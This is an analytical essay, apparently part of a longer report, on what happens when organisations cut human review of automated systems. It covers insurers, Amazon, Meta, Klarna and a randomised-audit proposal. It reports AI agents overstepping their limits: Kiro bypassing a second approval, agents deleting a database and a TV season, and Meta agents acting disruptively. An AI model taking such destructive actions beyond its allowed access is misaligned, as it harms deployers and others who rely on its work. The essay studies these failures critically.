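In October 2024, Democratic staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accused UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS of putting money before medical judgment. The three insurers run private plans for older Americans under the public Medicare programme. The staff's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), covers requests for care after a hospital stay, such as a place in a rehabilitation centre.

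UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose every year as it automated parts of the process, according to Axios (2024). In 2022, Humana denied post-acute care at 16 times its overall denial rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The findings draw on more than 280,000 pages of the insurers' documents.

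These figures show more denials, but they don't show how many were wrong or how many the software caused. An insurer might have tightened its criteria in the same years. The cost motive is therefore an allegation, though many documents support it. Patients' families have made similar allegations in lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana, and UnitedHealth has said its prediction tool doesn't decide coverage. No company seems to have restored a human check in response. The nearest equivalent is legislation such as California's, which requires a clinician to make the decision.

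### Amazon's missing second approval

The recent cases involve real agents, but the evidence comes mostly from journalists and company statements. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro played a central part in a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The disruption affected one service in parts of mainland China.

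The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that the engineers in this incident and one other didn't need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected".

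The two accounts are compatible, because an access setting that is too generous is one way for an agent to get past a checkpoint. Neither account describes a decision to save money on approvals. Amazon was encouraging its engineers to use AI tools and tracking how many did, which suggests it wanted faster adoption. It later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

A second story, about Amazon's shopping site, is more doubtful. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the site had several outages in one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica republished a Financial Times report as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), and many people took it to mean that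 Amazon was bringing back human review.

Amazon calls the report of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026), again citing the Financial Times, adds that somebody deleted the reference to AI from the briefing document before the meeting. Amazon could have been hiding a problem or correcting a draft.

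If Amazon's account is right, this is a case of automation bias. It isn't a confirmed case of a company cutting review and then restoring it. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. A limit on the size of any one change might have prevented that spread, no matter who made the change.

Other agents have done damage while unsupervised. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent in the editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season. Neither company is known to have removed a check to save money, and both may have given an agent more access than they realised. As of December 2026, there seems to be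 no well-documented case of a deployer cutting human review of an agent to save money and suffering a measured loss as a result.

### Meta's risk reviews and its plan for smaller teams

The closest example is Meta, where staff for years assessed whether new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misinformation. Until recently, these reviews were done almost entirely by people, according to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). Internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of them.

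According to heise online's *Internal documents*, the product team fills in a questionnaire under the new process and gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The system therefore starts from the team's own description of its product. If the team hasn't realised that a feature reveals where teenagers live, the questionnaire may not mention it. A human reviewer could miss this too, but could also ask a question that isn't on the form.

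Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, to streamline decision-making. It later cut jobs in its risk division, citing progress with automation, according to People Matters' *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move*. The cuts reduced its reviewing staff, but its stated motive was general efficiency, and no saving is on record. A former executive warned that less scrutiny would mean more risk. Nobody has publicly traced any harm to the automated reviews, and Meta hasn't published their error rate.

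A Reuters investigation by Katie Paul, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), revealed the larger plan in August 2026. Under Project OT, agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise the agents. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta confirmed the figure for certain teams and said cutting costs was one aim, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

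Meta's own data was discouraging. Compared with a year earlier:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent responding to those incidents | +70% |

Did Meta's systems become less reliable? Incidents rose much less than code changes, so the number of incidents per change fell by about 56%. But incidents per feature rose by about 3%, and each incident took about 21% longer to deal with. The company was making far more changes for each improvement that users saw, and every change was another chance to break something. (The comparison is rough, because the code figure covers only internal systems.)

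TechSpot reports that an internal Meta post from April described agents without enough oversight taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta laid off about 10% of its staff on 20 May, so the layoffs can't have caused those problems. The post is therefore better evidence about how the agents were supervised than about the effects of the job cuts.

The night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg cancelled planning for a second round of layoffs in November. Reuters couldn't establish why. Employees were in revolt, investors were questioning the spending on AI, and the productivity gains had fallen short, so the incidents may have had little to do with his decision. Meta isn't known to have restored any checks.

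### When there is nobody to complain to

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both reversed cuts in customer service. Klarna, a payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily and quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot. It reversed the decision in August, after a union challenge, and admitted that it hadn't properly considered what the business needed.

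Customers could turn to these workers when the software's answer was wrong or the problem was unusual, though the workers hadn't been reviewing its answers. Removing them therefore doesn't change the review rate, but it makes errors harder to correct, much as Michigan's poor notices did.

The bank changed course within weeks, while Robodebt lasted for years. One likely reason is that bad customer service quickly hurts a bank. Its phone queues get longer, and unhappy customers can take their money elsewhere, whereas welfare recipients can't switch to another government department.

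Meta has replaced many of its content moderators with AI systems, and the remaining teams are much smaller. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian the software wrongly removes posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

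Both could be right. Suppose human moderators used to make 100 wrong decisions and appeals corrected 60, leaving 40. If the AI systems make 87 and overstretched staff now correct only 45% of those, about 48 remain. More users would be stuck with a wrong decision even though the software is more accurate. Meta's average could also hide worse results in less common languages.

### Comparing failed cuts with uneventful ones

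In the cases of real harm, the organisation saved money immediately and the errors came to light later. Other people suffered most of the harm, nobody measured the error rate in time, and mistakes were difficult or impossible to correct. Comparing these cases with cuts that caused no visible harm is a useful test of whether these shared features matter.

Human review was cut to save money in at least two cases. A software company let AI take over much of its code review, and reverts did not rise. In Claude Code's auto mode, a software reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

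| Case | Who bore most of the errors | Error rate measured at the time | Could errors be corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | Apparently not | One debt at a time |
| Michigan | Benefit claimants | No | Often too late to appeal |
| Uber | Other road users | Managers rarely checked operators | No, the harm was a death |
| Software company | The company and its customers | Partly, through reverts | Usually, by undoing the change |
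| Auto mode | Mostly the user | Yes, in tests | Often, through version control |

The failures differ most clearly from the other cases in who suffers from the errors and how easily they can be undone. A developer whose agent breaks the build notices within minutes and has every reason to fix it. The person who received a false debt notice was just as motivated but had little power to change the system. Immediate savings don't distinguish the failures, because the software company and auto mode's users also saved time at once. Measurement is only a partial difference, because reverts reveal little about hidden defects.

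The cases also differ in what replaced the reviewer. The software company and Anthropic replaced people with a different check. Robodebt replaced an investigation with a calculation, and Michigan let the same system make and confirm accusations. Uber did not replace its second operator. On this evidence, cutting human review seems much less dangerous if another check for errors takes its place.

Five cases are too few to establish any of this. The cuts that passed without incident are also recent, and auto mode became a default only in August 2026. Michigan's system ran for almost two years before the agency promised to double-check its findings, so someone who judged it after four months might have listed it as a success.

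### The cuts that nobody reports

The bigger difficulty is that failures are more likely to be reported than successes. A journalist will write about an agent that deletes a television season, but not about a company that dropped an approval step and noticed no difference. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The list is evidence that such damage happens, but we can't tell from it whether an unsupervised agent causes damage once in a thousand actions or once in a billion, because nobody counted the actions that went well.

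Suppose 1,000 organisations cut human review, and 50 of the cuts cause serious harm. The press reports 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950. A reader then sees 50 cases, 80% of which caused serious harm, although only 5% of all the cuts did.

Unreported harm can also make cuts look safer than they are. Some of the 950 may have caused harm that nobody has noticed, or that the victims couldn't trace to a missing reviewer. Auditors and parliamentary inquiries can expose errors at public bodies, but a private company's internal errors often stay private unless employees leak them. In June 2026, the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* classified Meta's moderation plan as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had been reported. Employees' complaints about wrongly removed posts appeared five months later.

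The same problem affects any list of warning signs. Suppose 45 of the 50 harmful cuts went ahead without anyone measuring the error rate. If 855 of the 950 uneventful cuts also went unmeasured, the risk is 5% with or without measurement. If only 380 of them went unmeasured, about 11% of the unmeasured cuts caused harm, compared with less than 1% of the measured ones. The failures are identical in both scenarios, so we can't distinguish the scenarios by studying failures alone.

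A deployer can get better evidence by randomizing its own cut in review. It could stop reviewing a random nine tenths of one kind of action and keep reviewing the rest as before. After a few months, it could investigate equal random samples from both groups and compare the errors that got through, including those that affected outsiders. Michigan could have done this with fraud findings in 2013, before it automated accusations against thousands of people.
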